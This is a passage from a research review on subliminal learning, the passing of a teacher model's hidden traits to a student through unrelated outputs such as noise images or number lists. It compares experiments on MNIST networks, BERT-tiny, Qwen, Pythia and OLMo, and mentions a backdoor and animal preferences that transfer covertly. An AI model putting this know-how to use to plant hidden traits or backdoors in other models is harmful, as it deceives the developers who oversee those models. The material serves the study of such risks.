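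This is only a conjecture, and the gradient measurements above neither support nor refute it because they cover whole networks, not individual subnetworks. One could test it by copying only the ticket's starting weights from the teacher into an otherwise fresh student and checking whether transfer returns. Brockers and colleagues found transfer between unrelated hidden layers, which suggests that a shared ticket in those layers is not always needed.

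The lottery-ticket research also gives some reason to doubt that the random starting weights are what matter. In larger networks, researchers could often find winning tickets only if they reset the weights to a point early in training rather than to their original random values. Similarly, two copies of a network that share some early training before separating often end up with weights that can be averaged with little loss of accuracy, while copies that separate at the very beginning may not. If subliminal learning depends on the same kind of structure, two language models with the same random weights but different pretraining data might have too little in common for traits to pass between them, and sharing early pretraining could matter more than sharing random weights.

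## Which parts of a small network have to match?

A student initialized from a new random seed differs from its teacher in every layer, so its failure to acquire a trait does not show which layer is responsible. Brockers and colleagues redrew the initial weights of a small digit classifier one layer at a time. They found that the teacher's and student's output layers have to match for the trait to transfer, but their hidden layers, which contain nearly all of the network's weights, can be completely different.

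### The digit test

The test uses MNIST, a set of 70,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A typical network passes the 784 pixel values through two hidden layers of 256 units each, then into two separate output heads. The class head outputs a score for each of the ten digits. The auxiliary head outputs between one and several hundred extra numbers with no assigned meaning. Both heads take the same input, the 256 values from the second hidden layer.

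The teacher trains on labelled digits, and only its digit scores count towards the loss. The auxiliary head's weights therefore keep their random starting values, but its outputs change because the internal state changes. The student then trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise, so its class head still has its random starting weights when it later classifies digits.

An untrained class head can give the right answers only if the teacher's class head has stayed close to its starting point. Brockers and colleagues explain why it usually does. At the start, the class head assigns each digit a random direction in the space of internal states. Early in training, images of different digits are still mixed together there, so the head gets no clear signal to turn. The hidden layers do get a clear signal to move images of sevens along the "seven" direction and away from the others.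 After that, further training mostly lengthens the head's directions without turning them. A student that reproduces the teacher's internal state can therefore classify digits with its own untrained copy of the head.

The student's learning takes place in the hidden layers. In a similar network with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues froze both heads and trained only that layer. The student still reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 75.2% when nothing was frozen. When they trained only the auxiliary head, accuracy was 8.4%, the same as in an untrained network, because training this head changes nothing between the image and the digit scores.

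### Predicting transfer from the first update

Madl tested whether coverage, calculated before training the student, can predict the amount of transfer in a network of this kind with layers of 784, 256 and 256 units. Coverage is the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's displacement, measured here over the hidden layers' weights.

Madl trained students on 54 kinds of noise, which differed in properties such as average brightness and smoothness. The rank correlation between coverage and the students' accuracy on digits was about 0.95. The size of the first update predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36. So did how closely the student ended up matching the auxiliary outputs, with a correlation of −0.13, which means a student can do well at the task it trains on and learn very little about digits.

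Coverage also correctly predicted a surprising result. Noise with only fine-grained detail had a coverage of 0.056, which corresponded to a predicted accuracy of 81.5%, and the students reached 82.5%. Madl had expected this noise to transmit little, on the assumption that it has nothing in common with the smooth shapes of digits, but recognising digits depends on edges and strokes, which are fine detail too. In another test, Madl varied the proportions of two kinds of noise in a mixture while keeping its overall strength constant. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

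The students acquire traits specific to their teacher. When a teacher had learned digits with scrambled labels, its students gave the scrambled labels too.

All 54 conditions used students with the teacher's starting weights. When the teacher instead came from another seed, coverage was zero or negative, which correctly predicted the chance-level accuracy described earlier. A new seed redraws both output heads as well as the hidden layers, so this failure alone doesn't show that the hidden layers have to start out alike.

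### Redrawing one part at a time

Brockers and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same starting weights, then randomly redrew the weights in selected parts of the student before training it. They repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and varied the number of auxiliary outputs.

| Part of the student with new random weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Rises with the number of auxiliary outputs and approaches the teacher's |
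| First hidden layer, second hidden layer, or both | Lower, but well above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | At chance, whatever the number of auxiliary outputs |

In the version with ten auxiliary outputs, the two hidden layers contain 98% of the network's weights and the class head contains less than 1%. Redrawing only the class head's weights removed the effect entirely.

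A student with a new class head would fail on average even if it had learned the teacher's internal state perfectly, with all sevens in one place and all fours in another. A new random head is as likely to label the sevens "four" as "seven", because the random draw doesn't favor any digit. Averaged over many draws, accuracy must therefore be one in ten. Individual students can still do better by luck. If each of the ten groups gets a random label, about a quarter of students will have two or more labels right and score at least 20%, so a single run with a new class head is very weak evidence.

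This failure concerns how the student's knowledge is measured. A student with a new class head may separate the digits well internally, but its digit scores cannot show this.

### Why matching heads can be enough

The theorem about shared starting weights cannot explain how a student with new hidden layers learns digits from noise. Brockers and colleagues offer a different explanation, which a network with only two numbers in its internal state can illustrate. Suppose the teacher's internal state for some image is (3, 1), and the auxiliary head outputs the sum of the two numbers and the first minus the second, which are 4 and 2. A student with the same auxiliary head can produce 4 and 2 only if its internal state is also (3, 1), regardless of how its hidden layers compute it. If the class head outputs "seven" whenever the first number is larger, the student will give the same answer as the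 teacher.

If the student has an auxiliary head that computes the second number minus the first, the student can match the outputs 4 and 2 with the internal state (1, 3). The shared class head will then give the wrong answer.

When a network has fewer auxiliary outputs than numbers in its internal state, matching those outputs determines only part of the state. For example, if the state is two numbers and the only auxiliary output is their sum, an output of 4 fits (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). With m auxiliary outputs and an internal state of d numbers, the student recovers roughly a fraction m/d of the teacher's signal for each digit, which is about 4% for ten outputs and 256 numbers. Students with new hidden layers therefore need many auxiliary outputs.

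In the most favourable experiment, the student had new hidden layers and 500 auxiliary outputs, and trained on five million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head so that neither could drift. The student reached 96.82% accuracy on digits, and the teacher 96.86%. The network's internal state has only 256 numbers, so 500 auxiliary outputs normally determine it completely. This student was therefore in effect copying the teacher's internal state on noise images, though it still had to generalise from noise to digits. It did about as well as its teacher with only the heads in common, whereas the paper's appendix concludes that good accuracy requires both a shared auxiliary head and shared starting weights.

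A student that shares the teacher's starting weights needs much less information from the teacher. A single auxiliary output was enough for such a student to reach about 83% accuracy when it saw enough noise images. By the estimate above, a student with new hidden layers would get less than half a percent of the teacher's signal from a single output.

A shared start can also partly make up for a different auxiliary head. The student's internal state initially resembles the teacher's, so training can pull its auxiliary head back towards the teacher's head. Until that happens, the mismatch turns the student's updates away from the teacher's displacement. For small amounts of random noise added to the auxiliary head, Brockers and colleagues derive

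average cosine with noise ≤ (cosine without noise) / √(1 + r²)

where r is the size of the noise relative to the typical size of the head's weights. Noise half as large as the weights lowers the cosine by at least 11%, and noise equally large lowers it by at least 29%. The first hidden layer followed this curve closely, while the second lost its alignment faster. If the hidden layers and the auxiliary head are both new, the student has nothing to anchor it, and the theory predicts that it will learn a randomly rotated version of the teacher's internal state.

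### Different architectures and other limits

Because only the heads have to match, the student can have a different architecture. Brockers and colleagues found transfer to students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and to a convolutional network with about the same number of weights. Convolutional networks detect local patterns in an image, and noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel does not activate them reliably, so the researchers trained this student on smooth, cloud-like noise instead. Every student's last hidden layer had 256 units, like the teacher's, so that both networks could use the same heads.

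The student also needs roughly the right capacity. A student whose first hidden layer was too narrow could not reproduce the teacher's outputs. When the layer was very wide, the student fitted the noise images it trained on but matched the teacher poorly on new ones.

More training data and more auxiliary outputs can only partly substitute for each other. With a shared start and 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy to at most about 29%. With one auxiliary output, accuracy peaked at the 83% mentioned above, then declined as the number of images grew. Harder tasks transferred less well. On subsets of EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, the students' accuracy fell much faster than the teachers' as the number of classes increased.

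A shared start did not guarantee transfer either. Brockers and colleagues gave teachers and students the same starting weights and made the last hidden layer wider. The teachers continued to do well, but the students improved at first and then collapsed at very large widths. In a wide layer, random errors in the gradient add up across many dimensions and slowly turn the heads away from their starting directions. Freezing the student's auxiliary head prevented much of the collapse, while freezing the class head helped less. Some of the decline remained even with both heads frozen.

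### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Madl concludes that transfer in the digit network depends on the starting weights of the hidden layers, while Brockers and colleagues conclude that these weights need not match between teacher and student. Their measurements are compatible because Madl's students from another seed had a new auxiliary head and a new class head as well as new hidden layers. The new class head alone would be enough to put their average accuracy at chance, even if they had learned the teacher's internal state perfectly. The same applies to Li and colleagues' students with different starting weights.

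Madl knew of the conflict and proposed a different resolution, in which the importance of the start depends on the kind of output head. To test this, Madl gave a pretrained language model a preference for a particular word and had students match only the outputs of an extra, frozen random head. Students with the teacher's base model acquired more of the preference than students with a different one for all 16 random heads tried, though the effect was small (0.048 against 0.016). This supports the view that a shared start strengthens transfer through a random head, but the redrawn class head is enough to explain the digit results without this effect.

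The two papers differ over what coverage can rule out. Coverage compares weights position by position, and there is no reason to expect a student with unrelated hidden layers to move its weights in the teacher's direction. Neither paper reports coverage for students with new hidden layers and matching heads, but it would probably be close to zero, even though many of these students learned to classify digits. Low coverage is therefore good evidence against transfer only when the student shares the teacher's starting weights.

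Repeating the new-seed experiment with a different measurement would help. Researchers could train a simple classifier on the student's internal state, instead of using the student's untrained class head, and compare the result with the same classifier trained on a control student. This would detect knowledge that the class head cannot decode.

### A hidden label in a small Transformer

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, used a measurement of this kind on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Every sentence in their data has the form "a b then c ; report status", where a, b and c come from a vocabulary of ten tokens. Each sentence has a public label, which records whether a and b are the same, and a private label, which is a yes-or-no value computed from the three tokens by a fixed but arbitrary formula.

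The teacher trained on both labels. The students had no output for the private label and trained only to match the teacher's probabilities for the public one. Okatan and colleagues then froze each student and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the private label from its internal state. They define leakage as the probe's accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy of guessing.

Leakage was 0.236 for a student with the same base as the teacher, and 0.120 and 0.133 for two students with fresh random weights. Okatan and colleagues conclude that independent seeds protect against subliminal transfer and recommend using them as a safeguard in areas such as avionics.

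The comparison does not support this conclusion, because the same-base student started as a copy of the teacher after the teacher had learned the private label. In the digit test, by contrast, the student starts from the weights that the teacher had before its training. A copy of the trained teacher already gives the same public probabilities as the teacher, so it has nothing to learn from the teacher, apart from side effects such as random dropout during training. A probe on the teacher had an accuracy of 0.719, which is a leakage of 0.219. The student's leakage of 0.236 is about the same, given its confidence interval of 0.203 to 0.268, so it probably came from the copied weights.

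Okatan and colleagues also trained students on a second dataset, generated with a different seed.

| Student's starting weights | Training data | Leakage | Similarity to the teacher along the private-label direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the trained teacher | Same | 0.236 | 0.630 |
| Copied from the trained teacher | Different | 0.218 | 0.608 |
| Fresh | Same | 0.121 | 0.241 |
| Fresh | Different | 0.200 | 0.248 |

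On the different dataset, the fresh student's leakage was nearly as high as the copied student's. The last column shows how similarly teacher and student represent the sentences along the one direction that best predicts the private label in the teacher. Okatan and colleagues say this similarity determines the leakage. The two fresh students have almost the same similarity, yet one has much more leakage than the other.

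They also describe leakage of 0.12 to 0.13 as chance level, but they define chance as zero. Leakage of 0.12 means the probe was right 62% of the time, and the confidence interval for that student, 0.090 to 0.154, excludes zero.

This does not establish that the fresh students learned the private label from the teacher. The label depends only on the words in the sentence, and even an untrained network's internal state contains much information about those words. Ten tokens in three positions allow at most 1,000 different sentences, so a probe could also score higher because some test sentences were in its training data. Okatan and colleagues did not report a probe on an untrained network, or on a student whose teacher had never learned the private label. Without such a control, the 0.12 could be partly or entirely due to the probe. Madl cites these results to support the view that transfer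 depends on the initialization, but they are weak evidence for either side.

### From two heads to one vocabulary

A language model has a single output head, with a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Brockers and colleagues suggest that in the owl experiment, the rows for number tokens act as the auxiliary head and the row for "owl" acts as the class head. A student with the teacher's base model starts with the same weights as the teacher in both heads and in the hidden layers, so we cannot use experiments within one base model to determine which of the two, heads or hidden layers, has to match.

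The number of readings also differs. A language model's head computes far more scores than its internal state has numbers, which is why Li and colleagues call it a "lossless" channel. Their argument treats the head's rows as random and independent, but the rows of a trained head are correlated, as the entangled tokens described earlier show. The argument also applies at most to soft-label distillation.

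When the teacher and student share a base model, matching a few numbers in the teacher's hidden state may be enough to transmit a trait. Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to match a cat-loving teacher on only a few of the 3,584 numbers in its hidden state. Students that matched two to five numbers named cats 50% to 63% of the time, compared with about 6% for those that matched one and about 3% without the teacher's influence. This resembles the result for the digit students that shared the teacher's initialization and learned from a single auxiliary output.

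However, the mechanism may differ between language models and the digit network. Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning in language models as the student acquiring a steering vector. They tested the same idea in the digit network by training only the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so they left the digit result unexplained.

Digit classifiers and language models differ most clearly when the student has a different random start. A digit classifier from a new seed has a class head that has never learned anything about digits, so it fails on average whatever its hidden layers have learned. A separately pretrained language model already has a working output row for "owl", because pretraining fitted that row to the model's own internal state. If training on another model's outputs moves that state towards owls, the model can express the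 preference. The chance-level results with digits therefore give little reason to expect transmission to fail between separately pretrained language models.

It is uncertain whether number tokens relate to internal state similarly enough in such a student and its teacher. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models in the same family arrange their tokens similarly, and predict that traits could pass between such models even if their hidden layers differ. They leave open whether this extends to models with different tokenizers.

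## Is sharing a base model enough?

Sharing a base model is not enough, because a teacher often fails to pass on a trait to a student with the same base model. Studies from 2026 disagree about what else is needed. In June, Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning happens only with LoRA, and Blank and colleagues concluded that it also needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Later experiments overcame both limits, mostly by changing the learning rate or adding data. Many of the earlier failures therefore came from a particular training setup, and the same could be true of failures between different models.

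### LoRA rank and the learning rate

Nief and colleagues trained students at many LoRA ranks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using 10,000 number lists per dataset and a single learning rate. Transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, stronger in the middle and weak again at the highest. The rank at which it peaked depended on the animal. In one set of results for Qwen, students named cats most often at rank 8 (39% of answers, against a baseline of 9.5%) and eagles most often at rank 128 (72%, against 4.7%). The preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and full fine-tuning transferred no preferences.

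The particular numbers in the lists mattered too. Changing the random seed that generated the teacher's lists affected the outcome much more than changing the seed for the student's training, so two groups can follow the same procedure and get different results.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a cat-loving Qwen teacher. They found the same inverted U at the learning rate Nief and colleagues had used. But when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer of the preference fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. The same decline appeared for owls, dogs and dolphins.

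The lowest-rank students had failed because they needed a larger learning rate and had barely trained without it. Nief and colleagues set α equal to r, so the adapter adds BA to the weights without scaling it. BA is a sum of r components, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Adam moves every entry of A and B by about the same amount per step, whatever the rank, so at a given learning rate a rank-1 adapter changes the model much less than a rank-64 adapter does.

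An earlier LessWrong post by Feng, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), reports that rank-256 and fully fine-tuned students trained on 10,000 lists stayed at the untrained model's level at every learning rate tested.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, after excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts new number lists. Choosing it that way left the results for cats and dolphins much the same, but the owl and dog traits then transferred little at any rank. Whether a trait transfers can therefore depend on what the person training the student optimises for.

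### Why more data helps

Students at higher ranks needed more data. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 25,800, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and the fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000, students at every rank Feng and colleagues tested acquired a strong preference, and so did the fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning needed a million lists to transfer the preference for dogs.

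Feng and colleagues attribute these results to regularization, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its examples too freely. A low LoRA rank is one form, because it limits the directions in which the weights can change, and a penalty on large weight changes is another. If regularization explains the results, adding a penalty should help a high-rank student as much as lowering its rank would.

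Without a weight penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists named cats 0% of the time. Adding a penalty that shrank the adapter's weights slightly after every step raised this to 78%, and a rank-256 student with the same kind of penalty reached 79%. A rank-8 student without a penalty reached 62%. High-rank adapters can therefore transmit the trait from a small dataset, but they don't under ordinary training.

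In this account, a student can learn to predict the teacher's lists either by memorising individual lists or by making a general change that shifts its choice of numbers much as the system prompt shifted the teacher's. The general change also strengthens the student's preference for cats. Memorising becomes harder with every new list, while the general change stays the same size, so a tight limit on the weights or a large supply of different lists favours the general change.

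An analysis of the students' weights supports the idea that the preference is a simple change. Feng and colleagues took an owl student that had been fully fine-tuned on a million lists and split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions. The eight largest directions made up only 3% of the change's squared size. However, when the researchers kept just those eight and scaled them up to the size of the whole change, the model named owls 86% of the time, as often as the full student did. This was a single training run, but it suggests that the preference occupies a few directions even when training has changed many others.

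Repeating the same lists is less effective than adding new ones. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over 10,000 lists, or about 6,000 training steps. The high-rank students still acquired less of the preference for cats than students that made two passes over 25,800 lists, in about 800 steps. Within a few passes, the students had memorised their training lists and stopped improving on new ones. This preference kept rising slowly, though, so extra passes have some effect, as Blank and colleagues found with peacocks.

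In a related explanation, Feng proposes that teachers with different favourite animals would write the same number at most positions in a list and different numbers at a few. Those few positions help identify the teacher's preference, and repeating a list adds no new ones. Feng notes that this does not explain why low ranks need so much less data than high ranks.

The post also identifies a flaw in the cat lists that Blank and colleagues released. Some experiments in both Feng's post and the later paper used these lists. The program that generated them restarted from the same random seed for every request, so the first number in each list varied about as much as a uniform draw from 100 numbers. In freshly generated lists, it varied about as much as a draw from nearly 800. Feng and colleagues repeated the 40-pass experiment on fresh lists and reached similar conclusions, so the flaw does not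 explain why repetition failed.

Regularization is probably only part of the explanation. A backdoor that makes a model answer in French when a question contains a female name passed most strongly at ranks 3 to 8, rather than at the lowest rank. Feng and colleagues suggest that a more complex trait needs more directions, but they tested only one teacher for this backdoor. The way the teacher gets its trait also matters. When they gave the teacher a trained steering vector instead of a system prompt, 10,000 lists were enough for students at every rank from 1 to 256 to acquire the preference about equally, and fully fine-tuned students acquired it too.

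### The dispute over optimisers

Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights with very large gradients. Under SGD, the updates to these weights overwhelm a weak but consistent push towards the trait, whereas Adam scales those updates down.

One of their own tests suggests that the student does not need a fully adaptive optimiser, and that it is enough to keep a few weights from dominating. They froze the 10% of weights with the smallest Adam scaling and trained the rest with a common scale, and the student still acquired the preference.

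Other groups obtained transfer with plain SGD without freezing anything. Nief and colleagues found about as much transfer with it as with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Feng and colleagues needed more distinct lists with SGD than with AdamW. After 4,500 steps at rank 8, their SGD student had acquired the preference for cats from 100,000 different lists, but not from 30 passes over 10,000, which were enough with AdamW. Their learning rate for SGD was 3, 15,000 times the rate they used for AdamW. They also report that Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer with SGD when the teacher had a steering vector.

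Tang and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW on Pythia-160M, training on 10,000 lists for 20 passes. With LoRA, SGD transmitted preferences for dogs and lions at least as strongly as AdamW did, though SGD used a learning rate several hundred times larger. Under full fine-tuning, SGD transmitted both preferences more weakly, while AdamW transmitted neither at any of eight learning rates. AdamW's failure wasn't simply due to changing the model too little, because at one of those learning rates it damaged the student's predictions of ordinary text at least as much as SGD did in its successful runs.

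This damage limits what we can conclude from the Pythia result about normal training. The successful students' average loss on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4 nats, so they typically gave the correct next token roughly 3 to 50 times less probability than before. Control students deteriorated less.

Transfer therefore does not require an adaptive optimiser, although one makes it easier in some settings. The groups have not fully resolved their disagreement. Nief and colleagues report transfer with SGD in Qwen, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same settings, and Feng and colleagues achieved it only with many more lists.

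These results also show that plain SGD, the optimiser assumed by the theorem about shared starting weights, can transmit traits in language models. This weakens the earlier objection that it does not. However, the learning rate was thousands of times larger than Adam's, so the student's steps may have been far too large for the theorem to apply.

### The prompt during training and testing

A student can acquire a preference but show it only in a particular context. Qwen2.5-7B's default system prompt is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." In most experiments, this prompt is present both when the student trains on the lists and when it answers questions about animals. Nief and colleagues varied the prompt at each stage. The table gives the percentage of answers that named wolves at rank 32, where the baseline was 8.9%.

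| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| No system prompt | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with the ChatGPT prompt. Students trained with other prompts scored almost the same in those last two tests, 13.0% and 18.8%. These scores are all above the baseline, probably because Qwen names wolves more often under those prompts anyway, so there is little sign that any of the acquired preference survived the change of prompt.

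To find out where the preference came from, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA adapter on and off for individual tokens. Leaving it on only for the tokens of the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect, and switching it off only for those tokens removed most of it. Without a system prompt, the formatting tokens that mark chat turns played the same role. The student had apparently learned to respond to tokens that appeared in every training example.

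Using the same prompt for training and testing does not guarantee transfer. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both, the student named owls only 1% of the time at rank 32, compared with 16% for the Qwen prompt. A version of the prompt that named Claude and Anthropic raised the rate for owls to 41% but lowered the rate for cats from 12% to 2%. Nobody has explained why a name in the prompt would have opposite effects on the two animals.

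Nief and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they removed the chat format. This dependence may be specific to chat-trained models, because Tang and colleagues' Pythia students acquired preferences from plain text.

### Which traits and models fail

Blank and colleagues proposed a way to predict which preferences will pass from teacher to student. They measured how a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal activations while it reads requests for number lists, and averaged the shift over many requests. They then removed the system prompt, added the average shift to the model's activations, and asked for its favourite animal. The trait is steerable if the model often names the animal from the prompt. They reasoned that a student learns roughly this shift from the lists, so a shift that does not make the model name the animal cannot give the student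 a visible preference.

Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, steerability and transfer had a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering never produced the target answer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of these animals. Steerability also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

Feng and colleagues later transmitted two of those four preferences, for frogs and rabbits, in the same Qwen model. Students acquired them strongly at rank 1 with a suitable learning rate, though the researchers ran each experiment only once. These animals needed a higher learning rate than cats, and only a narrow range of rates worked. A preference for kangaroos, which had failed to pass in the first study, also passed in both of its runs. A preference for leopards still did not pass reliably. Steerability therefore predicted which traits would pass under Blank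 and colleagues' settings better than it predicted which traits can pass at all.

Tang and colleagues tested steerability differently, by comparing 102 Pythia-160M teachers that all preferred dogs but had been fine-tuned differently. The more steerable teachers transmitted more, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is simpler to measure, already explained 74% of the variation in the ranks of the students' results, and steerability added only 0.3 percentage points. Since every teacher preferred the same animal, this result does little to explain why a preference for cats passes more easily than one for frogs, which was Blank and colleagues' question.

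The evidence about which models fail to acquire traits is also mixed. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B for cats, eagles and wolves, while Blank and colleagues, who tested different animals and used different settings, found that some preferences passed in the same model. Llama is therefore not immune, although it may be harder to influence than Qwen. Gemma-3-4B acquired preferences in both groups' experiments, but Blank and colleagues found the effect much weaker than in Qwen. The LessWrong post *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* calls subliminal learning "very brittle" and says that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which traits will pass.

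### What a failure between different models can show

Blank and colleagues tested transfer between models of different sizes with 10,000 lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model that preferred cats. A student made from the same model went from naming cats 2% of the time to 68%, while students made from four other sizes of Qwen2.5 changed by less than 4 percentage points in either direction. The 7B student's result shows that the lists could transmit the preference and that the general procedure worked. The other four students may still have failed to acquire it only because they needed a different learning rate, more passes or more data.

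Dataset size is a particular concern. If some students need 500,000 lists to acquire a preference from a teacher with the same base model, a student with a different base model may well need as many or more. When Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million lists generated by Qwen, the student acquired a small but clear preference for cats.

The test can also miss a weak preference. In Feng's post, a student fully fine-tuned on 500,000 lists almost never named cats during the first thousand steps, although the probability it assigned to the word "cat" rose smoothly throughout. The model drew its answers only from its most probable tokens, so "cat" could not appear until it had become one of them. Measuring the probability directly would have revealed the change much earlier.

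A more convincing test would therefore use several learning rates, much larger datasets, and the same system prompt in training and testing. It would measure the model's probability of naming the animal as well as its sampled answers. It would also use lists from more than one run of the teacher, because some sets of lists transmit much more than others.

Trying many settings creates the opposite risk, that transfer will seem to occur when it hasn't. The best of fifty students may name the teacher's animal unusually often by chance, especially if training has made its answers erratic, so control students need to go through the same search. In their comparison of optimisers, Tang and colleagues trained a control student for every student, chose the learning rate with one set of questions and then measured transfer on another set.

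## Can separately pretrained language models pass traits to each other?

They can, although usually only weakly. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists generated by teachers from a different pretraining run, and some of these students acquired the teacher's preference for an animal. This happened between models with different random starts, pretraining text, sizes and architectures. It happened much less often than between copies of one model, and the gains in preference were smaller.

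### Pairs that differ in one respect

The number-list experiments start from Pythia-160M, a model with about 160 million weights that was pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and other documents. The PolyPythias release includes variants of the same size. Its "data-seed" models started with Pythia-160M's initial random weights and were trained on the same text in a different order, while its "full-seed" models had both new random weights and a new order.

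For a second model family, Tang and colleagues used OLMo models from the DataDecide project, each with about a billion weights. Each model was trained on one of three large text collections (Dolma, DCLM-baseline or C4). Models with the same seed number started from the same random weights whichever collection they were trained on, so the researchers could vary the training text and the starting weights independently.

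The Pythia teachers preferred dogs, cats, lions or pigs, and the OLMo teachers preferred elephants. The researchers used LoRA to train each student on 10,000 number lists from its teacher, then measured how likely the student was to name the teacher's preferred animal when completing fifty unfinished sentences. Most pairs of models had ten teachers with different fine-tuning settings, and the researchers trained students on each teacher's lists using 30 to 56 different training settings. A single pair therefore gave several hundred students per animal.

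### The mislabelled models

Testing the effect of the initial weights alone requires two models trained on the same text in the same order, but starting from different random weights. PolyPythias includes three "weight-seed" models that were supposed to differ from Pythia-160M only in their initial weights.

Tang and colleagues examined the saved checkpoints and found that the label is wrong. Before the first training step, each weight-seed model's weights differ from Pythia-160M's by about as much as two independent random draws would. After one step they are identical to Pythia-160M's, so something in the training program apparently replaced them. The team also checked the weights for vocabulary entries that never occur in the training text. Training shrinks these weights without changing their direction, and in the finished models they still point the same way as after the first step.

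The weight-seed models were therefore near-repeats of Pythia-160M, with the same starting weights and data order. They differed from it in the values the Adam optimiser had stored from the first batch of text, which were computed with the discarded weights, and in small numerical effects during training. Even so, by the end of pretraining their weights were about as far from Pythia-160M's as those of models trained on the text in a different order. Preferences also transferred much less well between them and Pythia-160M than between copies of Pythia-160M.

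A data-seed model and a full-seed model with the same number are not a suitable pair either, because the checkpoints showed that they were trained on the text in different orders. According to the release's description, the order was the same, so the two models would have differed only in their random initialization.

The researchers therefore pretrained two new versions of Pythia-160M with different initial random weights and the original data order. For comparison, they also repeated the original pretraining with the same initial random weights, data order and software version. The repeat ran on 8 graphics processors instead of 32, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Preferences passed between the repeat and the original only about as well as between models that share initial random weights but were trained on the text in different orders.

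"Shared initialization" can mean that two models started pretraining from the same random weights, or that they are copies of one pretrained model. Models pretrained separately from the same random weights may not pass traits to each other as copies of one pretrained model do, even if they were trained on the same text with the same recipe.

### Counting the students above every control

With so many students, some could succeed by chance, so Tang and colleagues also trained a control student at each training setting, on lists from the teacher's untuned base model. They count a student as an exceedance if it is more likely to name the animal than every control for the same pair of models and the same animal. With ten teachers and 30 training settings, each pair has 300 students and 30 controls.

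If the teachers' preference had no effect and all 330 models were interchangeable, an average of about ten of the 300 students (300/31) would still beat all 30 controls by chance.

A permutation test replaces this rough figure with one based on the data. Each training setting usually has ten students and one control. The test randomly picks one of these models to treat as the control at each setting, then recounts the exceedances. It repeats this reshuffling 20,000 times and compares the true count with the resulting counts. If none of them reaches the true count, the p-value is 1/20,001, or about 0.00005, the lowest this test can give.

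This method is suited to testing whether a trait can pass at all, because it can detect an effect that appears in only a minority of students, which an average might hide. We cannot use the count to estimate how large an effect to expect from an ordinary training run.

### Results for number lists

In the table below, the chance level is the share of exceedances for which only 5% of the reshuffles produced a higher share. The gains are percentage-point differences from the matching control and include only the students that beat every control.

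| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance level | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different random start and data order | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
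| **OLMo-1B** | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same random start, different corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different random start, same corpus | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Different random start and corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Across size or family** | | | | |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

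Preferences passed in both directions between the two sizes of Pythia, which cannot share a random start, and between Pythia and OLMo. Every row reached the lowest possible p-value. Models therefore do not need a shared random start or a shared base model to pass a preference through number lists.

The typical effect between unrelated models is tiny, however. When both the random start and the data order differed, 81% of students failed to beat the controls. In one set of runs, the researchers took the six dog teachers made from Pythia-160M that had the most effect on one full-seed model, and trained that model on each teacher's lists at 56 settings. Its probability of naming dogs ended up 0.5 percentage points above the control on average, with a median difference of 0.1 points. The largest gains in the table come from a small minority of students.

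Within the Pythia family, a shared random start strengthens transfer. Tang and colleagues compared the average gain for dogs over all students, including the unsuccessful ones. Students with the teacher's base model gained about 45 points more than students that differed from the teacher in both random start and data order. Students that shared only the random start gained about 7 points more than that same group, so most of the advantage of a shared base model comes from sharing the finished weights. Sharing only the data order had no detectable benefit for dogs.

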